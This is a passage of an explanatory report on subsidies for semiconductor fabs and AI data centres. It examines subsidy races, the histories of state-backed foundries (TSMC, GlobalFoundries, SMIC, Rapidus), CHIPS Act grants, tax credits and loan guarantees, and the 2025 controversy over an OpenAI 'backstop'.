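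Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to spend $10 billion to attract a fab. A country that subsidises alone wins business worth $14 billion, and the other loses business worth $8 billion. If both subsidise, neither takes business from the other, but each gains $4 billion from cheaper chips. These invented numbers give the first column of results below, in billions of dollars, with A's result before B's. If only B subsidises, the results are reversed.

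| Who subsidises | No supply risk | Fab insures its own country | One fab can insure both countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only A | +4, −8 | +14, −8 | +14, +2 |
| Both | −6, −6 | +4, +4 | +4, +4 |

Without a supply risk, A does better by subsidising, whether or not B does. A gains $4 billion instead of nothing if B doesn't subsidise, and loses $6 billion instead of $8 billion if B does. B faces the same choice, so both subsidise and each loses $6 billion. They would be better off with an agreement that stopped both from subsidising.

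Now suppose there is a 10% chance of losing Taiwanese supply during the fab's life, and that a home fab would save its country $100 billion if that happened. The fab's insurance value is then $10 billion. If neither country would share its chips in a crisis, two fabs give a combined gain of $8 billion, compared with $6 billion for one fab and nothing for none, so the second fab is worth building. With the other numbers unchanged, this holds only if the chance of losing supply is above 8%.

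If one fab could supply both countries and they trusted each other to share, their combined gain would be $16 billion, twice as much as with two fabs. But B would still prefer to build its own, because it would then gain $4 billion instead of $2 billion. A could pay B $3 billion not to build, leaving A with $11 billion and B with $5 billion. Allies can therefore gain by sharing the costs and the chips, as long as they would keep the promise to share during a shortage, which may be hard to believe in advance.

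Nobody knows the true probability, but a government can work out how high it would have to be to justify a proposed fab. The result also depends on how the subsidies affect chip prices. If the benefit from cheaper chips were $12 billion for each country instead of $4 billion, both would gain from subsidising even with no supply risk. Goldberg and colleagues think learning across borders could produce such a "race to the top". In February 2026 they were still working on the simulation that would test this.

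### The small gain to GDP so far

For data centres, supporters often point to the boom's contribution to the economy. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that the US buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the economy with one in which data centre investment had stayed on its 2015 to 2022 trend. Investment had risen above that trend by 1.3% of GDP, but imported equipment made up about one percentage point of this. Including the stock market boom raises the estimate to 0.6%.

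This is one model, and it assumes that 75% of the extra investment is imported. It also leaves out productivity gains from AI, which Furman thinks are starting to appear but are still "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, likewise found small effects on national productivity. If AI later makes workers much more productive, these figures could greatly understate the value of the buildout. But much of that gain would go to the companies that buy AI and those that sell it, so it wouldn't necessarily justify a subsidy.

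The US economy was also close to full employment, so some of the extra demand raised interest rates, which held back housing and other investment. Subsidising more data centres would probably displace some other construction. In a country with high unemployment, the boost to the economy could be larger, but most of the money for servers would still go abroad. Building a fab has a similar problem because many of its machines are also imported, but the fab then makes chips at home for many years.

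### Pooled allied funding for frontier computing

A more ambitious proposal is for allied governments to fund frontier AI together. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a US-led partnership with allied states and private companies to carry out the largest training runs at sites with extensive security controls. The partnership would start with a pilot project, increase investment according to the results and later bring in the remaining projects. Members would get access to the advanced chips they need.

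Part of the argument is about cost. Belfield expected that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4 and need a five-gigawatt data centre, which would cost $200 billion at about $40 billion per gigawatt. Belfield thought that almost no company could pay for such a run and that no start-up could raise the money. That would leave projects run by the richest technology companies, by single states, or jointly. Belfield thought a joint project could be more legitimate and secure than either alternative, and less likely to provoke rivals or lead to misuse.

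Private investors have since offered the money. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) gives Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that the US buildout will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. Stargate's planned capacity is already larger than the five gigawatts that Belfield expected, though spread over several sites. The companies may not be able to pay for everything they have planned, but it is hard to argue that frontier computing needs public money because nobody else will fund it.

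The security argument holds despite this reply. If someone steals a dangerous model, or a company trains one carelessly, much of the harm falls on people who were never the company's customers, so the company has too little reason to spend on preventing it. But a government can require better security without buying the data centre. Belfield's own proposals for domestic regulation would do this by letting companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. To justify the extra hundreds of billions, a partnership would have to achieve something these rules couldn't, such as giving smaller allies a real share in a system they can't build alone.

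The financial argument for public money could also return. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that the industry increasingly relies on debt structures that hide the real risk. In a credit panic, a group of allied governments could probably buy half-finished sites for much less than they would have paid to start them in 2026.

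## What happened to foundries built with state money

TSMC, the world's most successful foundry, started with government money. Later state-funded foundries have done less well. Abu Dhabi funded GlobalFoundries for years, but the company gave up on leading-edge chips in 2018. China has raised nearly $100 billion for its chip industry through a national fund, but its best foundry is still years behind TSMC. Japan is funding Rapidus, a newcomer that has not started commercial production.

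### How TSMC began

Taiwan's government began preparing more than a decade before it founded TSMC. It set up a state laboratory, the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), in 1973. ITRI acquired chip technology from the American company RCA and sent engineers abroad for training. National Taiwan University credits these engineers with laying the groundwork for Taiwan's chip processes and its skilled workforce.

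In 1985, Taiwan's government invited Morris Chang, a former Texas Instruments manager, to run ITRI. He became TSMC's chairman in 1987 and kept a leading post at ITRI until 1994, according to SEMI's *Oral History Interview*. Holding both posts was a conflict of interest, but it probably helped move people and knowledge from ITRI to TSMC.

The government would not pay for everything. It wanted an established foreign chipmaker to contribute manufacturing technology, according to the industry website AnySilicon. Texas Instruments and Intel refused. Philips of the Netherlands agreed to supply cash, technology and patent licences in return for 27.5% of the company. A state development fund took 48.3%, and Taiwanese companies and wealthy families bought the rest, some of them under government pressure.

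TechInsights, a chip analysis firm, puts the first funding round at $48 million and the total after two more rounds in 1988 at $282 million, or roughly $800 million in today's money. SemiWiki says Philips alone paid $58 million. That is more than the whole first round, so the $58 million probably includes later payments. If the state kept its 48.3% share in every round, it paid about $136 million.

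TSMC began production in a fab leased from ITRI, with processes well behind the best of the time. It didn't need the best ones, because its customers were small design companies that couldn't afford their own fabs. *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Ltd* explains that before TSMC, these companies had to buy spare capacity from large chipmakers. A large chipmaker could take that capacity back when its own products sold well, and it might also compete with the customer, whereas TSMC had no products of its own.

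TSMC listed its shares in Taipei in 1994 and in New York in 1997. The state gradually sold most of its holding but still owns about 6%, worth tens of billions of dollars. Philips had sold all its shares by 2008. TSMC paid for its later fabs mostly from its own profits, helped by generous tax breaks. By late 2025, it had about 70% of the world foundry market, compared with 7% for Samsung, according to TrendForce figures in Asia Times.

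### Abu Dhabi's long investment in GlobalFoundries

GlobalFoundries started with much more money than TSMC. AMD, a chip company that could no longer afford its own fabs, moved them into the new company in March 2009. A state investment company from Abu Dhabi, later part of the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, paid $2.1 billion for its stake, $700 million of which went to AMD. It also promised between $3.6 billion and $6 billion more over the next five years.

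The new foundry therefore had working fabs, experienced engineers and a large customer from the first day. It later bought Chartered, a Singaporean foundry, and licensed a 14-nanometre process from Samsung. In 2015, IBM paid it $1.5 billion to take over IBM's loss-making chip plants.

AMD was losing sales to Intel and could not fill GlobalFoundries' fabs alone. GlobalFoundries also struggled to get its newest processes working on time, and in 2016 AMD paid it for more freedom to buy chips elsewhere. When GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7-nanometre process in August 2018, AMD moved its most advanced chips to TSMC. Abu Dhabi could have afforded to continue, but it seems to have decided that the next process wouldn't win enough orders to pay for itself.

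GlobalFoundries has since built a viable business using older processes to make chips for cars, phones and industrial equipment. It listed its shares in October 2021 at $47 each. Mubadala sold some of its shares in March 2026, while GlobalFoundries bought back about $300 million of stock (GlobalFoundries, 2026). In May, Mubadala sold another block for $1.9 billion, leaving it with 73% of the company, according to EnterpriseAM's *Mubadala capitalizes on US stock rally with USD 1.9 bn GlobalFoundries sale*. Cleary Gottlieb, the seller's law firm, puts the May sale at about $1.8 billion in *Mubadala Technology Investment Company in Sale of GlobalFoundries Shares for $1.8 Billion* (2026).

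Whether Abu Dhabi has made money depends on the share price used. At the May price of about $86, its remaining stake was worth about $35 billion. Google's stock page later showed a price of about $48, which would make the stake worth $19 billion. Common estimates put Abu Dhabi's total investment above $20 billion. Counting earlier share sales, it had roughly broken even at the lower price and made a fair profit at the higher one. Either return is far below 9% a year, a rate at which money doubles about every eight years.

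Abu Dhabi also considered building a fab at home but never did. Its money supported plants in Germany, Singapore and the United States, so it gained a financial asset and some influence over a chipmaker, but no domestic production to rely on in a shortage.

### China's Big Fund

China's main vehicle for state investment in chips is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. It raised about 139 billion yuan ($22 billion) in 2014, 204 billion yuan ($29 billion) in 2019 and 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) in 2024. Most of the money came from the finance ministry, state-owned companies and, in the third round, the six largest state banks. The fund buys shares in companies throughout the chip industry, including memory makers and equipment suppliers, so only part of its money has gone to foundries. Cities and provinces often invest alongside it.

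SMIC, China's largest foundry, is older than the Big Fund. Richard Chang, a chip executive who had worked in Taiwan, founded it in Shanghai in 2000 with Chinese and foreign investors. SMIC hired many engineers from TSMC, which accused it of stealing trade secrets. SMIC settled with TSMC in 2005 and again in 2009, paying a total of $375 million and giving TSMC some of its shares. In 2020, the Big Fund and a Shanghai city fund agreed to invest $2.25 billion in SMIC's most advanced plant.

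SMIC has never been able to buy EUV machines because the Dutch government would not license their export to China, and the United States has restricted its access to American technology since December 2020. It still made 7-nanometre chips, which appeared in a cryptocurrency-mining machine in 2022 and a Huawei phone in 2023, about five years after TSMC's. SMIC used older lithography machines and printed the finest layers in several passes. This takes more steps and makes defects more likely, so each good chip costs more.

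The export controls helped SMIC in one respect, by pushing Huawei, one of the world's largest chip buyers, to find a supplier in China. From 2020, American rules stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips. Without those rules, Huawei would probably have stayed with TSMC, and SMIC would have had trouble selling its expensive 7-nanometre chips.

SMIC had sales of about $8 billion in 2024 and a gross margin of 18%, compared with 56% at TSMC. This is a modest commercial return on a great deal of public support. The policy has been much more successful if China's aim was to keep making fairly advanced chips after losing access to foreign suppliers.

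Other Chinese projects produced nothing. Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (HSMC) started in Wuhan in 2017 with plans for a 128 billion yuan ($20 billion) fab that would make 14-nanometre and then 7-nanometre chips. Its founders had little experience in chipmaking, but they persuaded a district government to back them and hired a former head of research at TSMC. They pledged their only advanced lithography machine to a bank as security for a loan. The money ran out in 2020, the district took over the company, and the staff lost their jobs in early 2021. The Big Fund had not invested in HSMC. Local officials were competing to attract fabs, and many couldn't tell which chipmakers were likely to succeed.

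### Rapidus and its missing customers

Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded Rapidus in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips on the northern island of Hokkaido. Published totals for its public funding vary mainly because they include different items.

- Digital Today's *Japan to inject about 6 trillion won into Rapidus* gives 2.35 trillion yen of support and counts 250 billion yen of government share purchases separately.
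- Nation Thailand's *Japan adds 631.5bn yen more to support Rapidus 2nm chip production* (2026) gives 2.454 trillion yen in April, which appears to include the first 100 billion yen of shares.
- Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (2026) gives about 2.9 trillion yen of planned support.

The 2.35 trillion yen of support and all the government's share purchases total about 2.6 trillion yen, or $16 billion. Argus' *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project* (2026) lists a further subsidy of around 300 billion yen planned for the 2027 fiscal year, which accounts for the rest of the 2.9 trillion yen.

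Private investors have put in very little by comparison. Rapidus (2026) reported total capital of 425 billion yen in June, of which 250 billion came from the government. The other 175 billion is about 6% of all public and private funding for the company. The private share is actually slightly smaller, because the investors include the state-owned Development Bank of Japan. Rapidus needs about 5 trillion yen ($31 billion) to reach stable production and wants to borrow more than 2 trillion of it. Jiji Press' *Japan’s Rapidus May Start Building 2nd Chip Plant in FY 2027* (2025) reports that the government plans to guarantee those loans, so taxpayers would also bear much of the lending risk.

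Rapidus's process comes from IBM, which made the first 2-nanometre chip in its New York laboratory in 2021, according to IBM Research's *Leading the future of semiconductors in Japan*. Rapidus sent more than 150 engineers there to learn it. IBM could teach them how to make the transistors, but it had given up its commercial chip plants in 2015 and so had no recent experience of making them in volume at a high yield. Japan's own logic chipmakers had stopped advancing at about 40 nanometres.

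Rapidus made working transistors in July 2025. In November 2026, unnamed insiders said that it still couldn't produce usable SRAM, the fast memory built into every advanced processor, and that it had needed to do so by the summer to stay on schedule. 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026) reports their account and says that dust in the clean room also caused trouble. Rapidus would not discuss the details. It kept its target of starting mass production between October 2027 and March 2028, and pointed to an outside panel that had found progress in September.

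On 3 December, Rapidus confirmed that some of its chips would be delayed to the fiscal year ending in March 2029 or later. It blamed customers' rising technical demands, according to 凤凰网's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026). The delay concerns the process design kit, the set of rules and models that engineers need to design a chip for a particular fab. In April, Rapidus (2026) had planned to release its kit generally by March 2027. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026), citing Nikkei, reports that the company will now finish a standard kit for cars and robots first, and one for AI data centres around 2028. The chips most likely to bring large orders will therefore come last. The company's explanation may be true, but trouble with SRAM would also delay the more demanding AI kit.

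More than 60 companies were in talks with Rapidus by March 2026, and about ten had received preliminary prices, according to TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Secures ¥167.6B Private Funding* (2026). In July, Tom's Hardware reported that none had signed a volume agreement. TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Launches Back-End Prototype Line* (2026) mentions an order from Canon for camera chips and a planned one from Fujitsu. These orders are consistent with the Tom's Hardware report if they are small or still at the design stage.

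The named customers also have close ties to Rapidus or the Japanese government. Canon and Fujitsu own shares in Rapidus. The government is giving Fujitsu up to 58.5 billion yen, and IBM's Japanese subsidiary up to 17.5 billion, to develop AI chips that the government expects Rapidus to make. The Canadian chip designer Tenstorrent is working with Rapidus on a chip under another state programme. Such orders could help Rapidus improve its yield, but they are weak evidence that an independent buyer would choose it over TSMC.

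*日本斥资1000亿，豪赌2nm* (半导体行业观察, 2026), a Chinese version of a Reuters analysis, cites an anonymous executive at a potential customer. The company already uses TSMC and fears that it couldn't return if it moved its chips to Rapidus and the project failed. An analyst at the research firm Omdia was more hopeful, because some buyers are too small or too low on TSMC's priority list to get the capacity they want. These buyers resemble TSMC's first market, but many small buyers can't afford to design a 2-nanometre chip.

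The planned scale is another weakness. Rapidus wants to go from 6,000 wafers a month to 25,000 within a year. At 25,000 a month for five years, the 5 trillion yen needed to reach stable production would come to about $21,000 per wafer, before materials, wages or any return. IBS expected 2-nanometre wafers to sell for about $30,000 each, which would leave little room for low yields or idle machines.

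### Why the results differ

| | Source of technology | Early customers | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | State laboratory, RCA, Philips | Design companies without fabs | Dominant foundry |
| GlobalFoundries | AMD, later Samsung and IBM | Mainly AMD | Profitable with older processes |
| SMIC | Hired engineers, licences, own development | Chinese and foreign designers, later Huawei | Advanced chips at high cost |
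| Rapidus | IBM | Partners and shareholders | No commercial production |

Customers seem to explain more of the difference between these foundries than money does. TSMC offered a service that design companies badly wanted and nobody else specialised in. GlobalFoundries offered roughly what TSMC already sold, usually later. SMIC got its most important customer for advanced chips through American export rules. A government elsewhere could reproduce that effect only by cutting its own companies off from TSMC. Rapidus promises fast turnaround for small orders, which might attract buyers, but it has not yet shown that they would pay enough for it.

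All four foundries received technology from outside, so a transfer agreement is not enough for a foundry to succeed. TSMC received processes that other companies had already used in production and improved them one generation at a time. Goldberg and colleagues found that foundries carry a lot of experience from one generation to the next. Rapidus is skipping those generations and going straight to the hardest process on the market.

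Patient owners helped GlobalFoundries and SMIC survive, but TSMC needed less patience because it became profitable within a few years. An owner also has to know when to stop paying, as Abu Dhabi did with leading-edge development when the orders didn't justify it. Japan's industry minister said in October 2026 that the government was ready to support Rapidus until it could support itself. Without a clear test of failure, officials could easily keep paying because they have already spent so much. Japan's state-backed Cool Japan Fund has lost money, and an unnamed official told Reuters that the fund's success or failure would be clear only after ten years and that nobody could take responsibility.

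Competition has changed the most. In 1987, an entrant needed a few hundred million dollars and had no large specialist foundry as a rival. Rapidus needs about a hundred times as much, before adjusting for inflation, and has to compete with TSMC.

### The foundries that people forget

A study of state-funded foundries that started with today's largest ones would suffer from survivorship bias, because it would miss most of the following cases. Singapore's state-owned technology group founded Chartered in 1987, the same year as TSMC and with a similar business. Chartered never caught up with TSMC, and the state investor Temasek sold its stake to Abu Dhabi in 2009. Malaysia's sovereign wealth fund sold its foundry, Silterra, in 2021 for about $65 million. The Chinese city of Chengdu signed a deal with GlobalFoundries for a $10 billion fab in 2017, but the venture closed without making a chip.

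One famous success is likely even when the odds of each attempt are poor. If every attempt has a probability p of producing a world leader, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If twenty independent attempts each had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 64%. A government considering the twenty-first attempt would still have only a 5% chance. If each attempt cost $15 billion, governments would spend an average of $300 billion per success. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a complete list of attempts from which to estimate the real ones. GlobalFoundries, SMIC, Rapidus and TSMC are a particularly bad sample because they are well known for their size or their success.

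Even if we knew the true success rate, we would not know what would have happened without the state. There is decent evidence that state money mattered for TSMC, because Intel and Texas Instruments had refused to invest. But small design companies needed a manufacturer, so somebody might have started a foundry a few years later, perhaps in another country. AMD might have sold its fabs to a different buyer or closed them. SMIC raised money and built fabs for 14 years before the Big Fund existed, so some of its later growth would probably have happened anyway. Rapidus almost certainly would not exist without the government, because private investors have contributed so little. It may therefore be the clearest case of investment that would not otherwise have happened, and also the least likely to earn its money back.

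### The best case for each side

The hopeful view is that a few large successes can pay for many failures. Taiwan's government put perhaps $136 million into TSMC and still holds shares worth hundreds of times that. Taiwan also gained an industry that other countries now spend billions trying to attract. A foundry that loses money can still be worth having if it keeps a country supplied in a crisis. SMIC is evidence that a determined state can get fairly advanced chips made without the best machines. On this view, Rapidus can succeed without beating TSMC if it makes good chips for customers who want a second supplier, and Japan can treat any losses as the cost of a more secure chip supply.

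A sceptic would reply that TSMC succeeded under conditions that no longer exist, when entry was cheap, the business model was new, and a private chipmaker risked its own money and technology. GlobalFoundries had a rich and patient owner and still couldn't keep up. SMIC's advanced business relies on a customer that can't buy from TSMC. A foundry provides no insurance until its yield is high enough to make chips in volume, and Rapidus may never reach that point.

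The sceptical argument is stronger for a newcomer at the leading edge. TSMC's early history supports training engineers over many years and entering a neglected market more than it supports trying to match the leader at once. The case for Rapidus would become much stronger if an independent customer placed a large order after seeing its yields.

Japan is also funding a safer option, two TSMC-led fabs in Kumamoto. By 2024, it had promised them up to about 1.2 trillion yen, less than half of the support planned for Rapidus. The first fab has made older-generation chips since December 2024, and TSMC plans to make 3-nanometre chips at the second from around 2028. These fabs leave Japan dependent on a Taiwanese company's engineers and manufacturing process. Rapidus could reduce that dependence if it succeeds.

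## Grants, tax credits, loans and guarantees

Japan has given Rapidus grants and bought its shares, and it plans to guarantee the company's loans. Each of these puts taxpayers' money at risk in a different way. The table shows how six common forms of aid, excluding share purchases, usually work.

| Form of aid | When the government pays | Who loses if the plant fails | Who gains if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
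| Grant | As the company builds | Taxpayers lose what they have paid so far | The company, unless it agreed to share profits |
| Investment tax credit | When the equipment enters service | Taxpayers lose the credit already given | The company |
| Loan | At the start | Taxpayers lose whatever a sale of the assets can't recover | The company, while taxpayers earn interest |
| Loan guarantee | Only after a default | Taxpayers, up to the guaranteed amount | The company and its lenders, while taxpayers earn any fee |
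| Purchase commitment | When the goods arrive | Mostly the company's investors | The company, and taxpayers if market prices rise above the agreed price |
| Local tax exemption | Over many years, as lost revenue | The town or state loses the revenue it gave up | The company |

The US CHIPS Act of 2022 offers grants, tax credits, loans and guarantees. It gave the Commerce Department $39 billion to support chip factories and $11 billion for research, and it created a separate tax credit with no fixed budget.

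### CHIPS Act grants

By mid-July 2026, Commerce had awarded about $31.7 billion of direct funding to 24 companies for 49 projects, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors. By April it had paid out $13.1 billion, including $7.9 billion to Intel. The other companies had received about $5.2 billion, or 22% of what Commerce had promised them.

The instalments depend on milestones, and GAO describes three kinds of deadline. A company loses nothing if it misses a milestone's anticipated date, but it loses that instalment if it misses the later due date. If it hasn't finished the whole project by the clawback date, Commerce can demand its money back. By April, eleven companies had completed 24 milestones, all by their due dates. Another 125 were in progress, nine of them behind their anticipated dates.

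These terms protect taxpayers well if a fab is never built. They help less if a company finishes its fab but can't find customers, and a clawback may recover little from a bankrupt company.

In August 2025, the Commerce Department dropped Intel's remaining milestones in return for shares. It also agreed to treat Intel's six projects as complete once the company had spent as much as the award on eligible costs, which it had already done. Intel's Ohio fab therefore counts as complete, although the Congressional Research Service reports that Intel doesn't expect to open it until 2030. Intel has received more than half of the CHIPS money paid out so far, and those payments are poor evidence of how much it has built.

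Grants can also be slow. Commerce announced its first final award in September 2024, two years after the act became law. Samsung and TSMC postponed production at planned US fabs while they waited, and TSMC cited uncertainty about its award as one reason. Some companies may have built more slowly because a grant was on offer.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that a grant of 4% or less of a project's value seemed "more appropriate" than some earlier awards. Samsung's $4.7 billion award was nearly 13% of its planned $37 billion investment. TSMC and Micron got below 4% by announcing more investment, and Micron's award grew by $275 million. The lower percentage doesn't save taxpayers money, and it is a better deal for them only if the companies would not otherwise have made the extra investment.

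Commerce has changed the research programme more drastically. It cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion, including $7.4 billion for Natcast, the nonprofit that ran a new national research centre. It has since given research money to individual companies, often in return for shares:

- In September 2026, it awarded up to $775 million to five companies for quantum computing, as Hsiao (2026), in *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached*, reports.
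- In October, it awarded up to $389 million to four companies for work on power semiconductors, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026).
- On 24 November, it awarded up to $38 million to Diraq, another quantum computing company, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026).

These are maximum awards, and little of the money will add to the country's capacity to make AI chips in the next few years.

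### The investment tax credit

A company that builds an eligible fab, or a factory for chipmaking equipment, can subtract 35% of the cost of the plant and its machines from its tax bill. If it owes too little tax to use the full credit, it can claim the rest in cash, which helps new companies without profits. Officials don't choose between applicants, and the law doesn't limit the total amount of credits.

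The credit is often worth much more than a grant. Samsung could receive up to $13 billion in credits on its $37 billion investment, nearly three times its grant. ITIF's *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025) called the credit more important than the $39 billion programme even when the rate was 25%. The credit now costs the Treasury $35 billion for every $100 billion of eligible investment, so its cost rises in a boom, when chipmakers need help least.

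In 2025 Congress raised the semiconductor tax credit from 25% to 35% for property that enters service after that year (Leddy, *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*). The higher rate covers fabs that were already under construction. GAO found that Commerce had taken the expected credit into account when it set the size of its grants, most of which Commerce had signed by January 2025. The increase could give Samsung up to $3.7 billion more for a project it had already agreed to build. Much of this extra money probably won't lead to more fabs.

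The credit was due to close to new projects at the end of 2026, and in August the leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee jointly called for an extension. One House bill would keep the credit until 2031 and expand it to cover materials used in chipmaking.

In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) calls the credit a subsidy for data centres and wants Congress to let it expire. The credit can make some data-centre chips cheaper to produce, but a data centre's owner can't claim it. The foundry receives about 3% of the cost of an AI data centre, so even a one-third cut in its prices would save the owner only about 1%. Memory makers can also claim the credit, which could increase the saving. However, chipmakers have little reason to pass the credit on to buyers while chips are scarce.

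### How the budget records a guarantee

When the US government gives a company $3.6 billion, the budget records a cost of $3.6 billion. Loans and guarantees work differently. Under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, the budget records the amount that the government expects to lose over the life of the loan, in today's money. This is the subsidy cost, and for a guarantee it is:

subsidy cost = present value of expected payments to lenders − present value of expected fees and recoveries

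Suppose the government guarantees a $30 billion loan to a data centre developer. The developer has a 20% chance of defaulting, and a default would cost 60% of the loan after a sale of the assets. The expected cost is:

$30 billion × 0.20 × 0.60 = $3.6 billion

That figure is before discounting. If any default would come in year five and the Treasury borrows at 4%, the expected cost in today's money is about $3.0 billion. An upfront fee of 2% would reduce it to $2.4 billion.

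On these assumptions, the government has an 80% chance of paying nothing and a 20% chance of paying $18 billion. The expected cost of $3.6 billion is an average of these outcomes, so the government would never pay that amount. The table ignores fees and discounting.

| | Finance supported | Cost in the budget | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | $3.6 billion | $3.6 billion | $3.6 billion |
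| Share purchase | $3.6 billion | $3.6 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Loan guarantee | $30 billion | $3.6 billion | $18 billion |

An agency with $3.6 billion to spend can therefore announce a project eight times as big if it uses a guarantee. The rules are particularly unfair to shares, because the budget records their full price even though the government may later sell them at a profit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Outdated Budget Rules Are Holding Back American Industrial Policy* argues that this pushes agencies towards loans and guarantees even when shares would suit the project better. It points to the US International Development Finance Corporation, which has bought fewer shares each year since 2022 as its budget has come under pressure. The article suggests recording 85% of the price of shares at first, and less if a programme's investments do well.

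Before the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, the US budget recorded cash only when it was paid or received, so a guarantee appeared to cost nothing when it was signed, while a loan of the same size appeared at its full amount. The current method is better, and it is reasonable if the risk is estimated well, but estimates for AI data centres may not be good.

Lenders have many years of data on defaults by homeowners and power companies, but almost none on defaults by AI labs. If the chance of default in the example were really 40%, the expected cost would be $7.2 billion. The agency wouldn't need to find the extra money, because the law automatically funds later increases in the estimated cost. Officials who want a project to go ahead therefore have little reason to estimate the risk of default pessimistically.

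Many borrowers could also fail together. Ten guarantees of $3 billion each would have the same expected cost as one of $30 billion. The chance of all ten borrowers defaulting would be about one in ten million if the defaults were independent, but it could be close to one in five if all ten depended on the same demand for AI computing. A private guarantor would charge extra for losses likely to come in a recession. The official subsidy cost includes no such charge, although the Congressional Budget Office also publishes "fair-value" estimates that include one.

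Commerce has made little use of CHIPS Act loans. It can spend up to $6 billion of the $39 billion on the subsidy cost of loans and guarantees, which could support up to $75 billion of lending. By January 2025, it had awarded $5.5 billion of loans to two companies. In 2026, it made a further loan of $1.3 billion to USA Rare Earth, a mining and magnet company that gave the government rights to buy shares valued at about $302 million.

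### Promises to buy

A purchase commitment could help a new foundry more directly than a guarantee, because it gives the foundry a customer. Suppose a government promised to buy 5,000 wafers a month at $30,000 each, or $1.8 billion a year. If the foundry never produced a good wafer, the government would pay nothing. If the market price fell to $20,000, taxpayers would overpay by $600 million a year. Lenders might finance the fab because of the contract, but they would still bear the risk that the process didn't work.

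The difficulty is finding a use for thousands of wafers of chips designed for that one foundry. Commitments are simpler for materials that many companies can use, such as copper. OpenAI proposed a reserve of such materials in 2025, in a much longer list of requests to the US government.

### OpenAI and the "backstop"

In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked the Energy Department for "capital and credit enhancement" for infrastructure. Credit enhancement makes a loan safer for the lender, for instance through a guarantee. On 27 October, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, sent more detailed requests to the White House science office.

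Lehane (2025) asked for the chip tax credit to cover AI data centres, AI server factories and makers of grid equipment. He requested grants, loans and guarantees for manufacturers of products such as transformers and copper, and wanted existing federal loan programmes to help pay for power lines. He also proposed a reserve of metals and raw materials for chips.

The letter did not ask for guarantees on OpenAI's own data centres, but the tax credit would probably have been worth more to OpenAI than a guarantee. If the whole cost of a $40 billion site qualified, a 35% credit would be worth $14 billion, nearly four times the expected cost of the guarantee in the example. On the $500 billion of data centres that OpenAI planned, the credit would be worth up to $175 billion.

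On 5 November, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop, she replied "Exactly", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. She said a guarantee would make borrowing cheaper and let a company borrow more against the same assets. If lenders financed 80% of a $40 billion site instead of 60%, for example, its owners would put in $8 billion instead of $16 billion.

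Friar retracted the remark that evening. She wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its commitments and that the word had "muddied the point".

The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, as Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) reports. He said it had discussed loan guarantees only for building chip fabs in the United States. He also suggested that governments could build and own computing capacity, according to CIOL's *Let the market decide*.

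David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had ruled out a federal bailout earlier that day. Tangermann's *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry* reports that he said others would take a company's place if it failed. On 7 November, unnamed officials confirmed that the administration was not considering a backstop, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

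Altman's distinction between fabs and data centres is reasonable, because a domestic fab could protect many other companies from a chip shortage. The Decoder's *OpenAI faces questions over calls for government support* (2025) reports that some critics, including the AI commentator Gary Marcus, thought his statement contradicted the October letter. It didn't contradict the letter's request for guarantees, which were for suppliers, but it is harder to reconcile with the tax credit. Altman wrote that taxpayers shouldn't bail out companies that make bad decisions, but the credit would have paid for 35% of a data centre even if the data centre later failed.

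Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, wrote to Sacks and the head of the science office on 18 November. In the letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she asked what help they planned to give AI companies and whether they had prepared an "explicit or implicit backstop". She also said that OpenAI wanted loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act for commercial data centres. That overstates the request, since Lehane had mentioned the act only in connection with manufacturers and raw materials.

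Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, on 29 January 2026 after the White House did not reply to her, according to her office's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026). She asked how OpenAI, which had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, would pay for nearly $1.4 trillion of spending commitments, and when it would seek a bailout. She asked for answers by 13 February.

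### What has changed since

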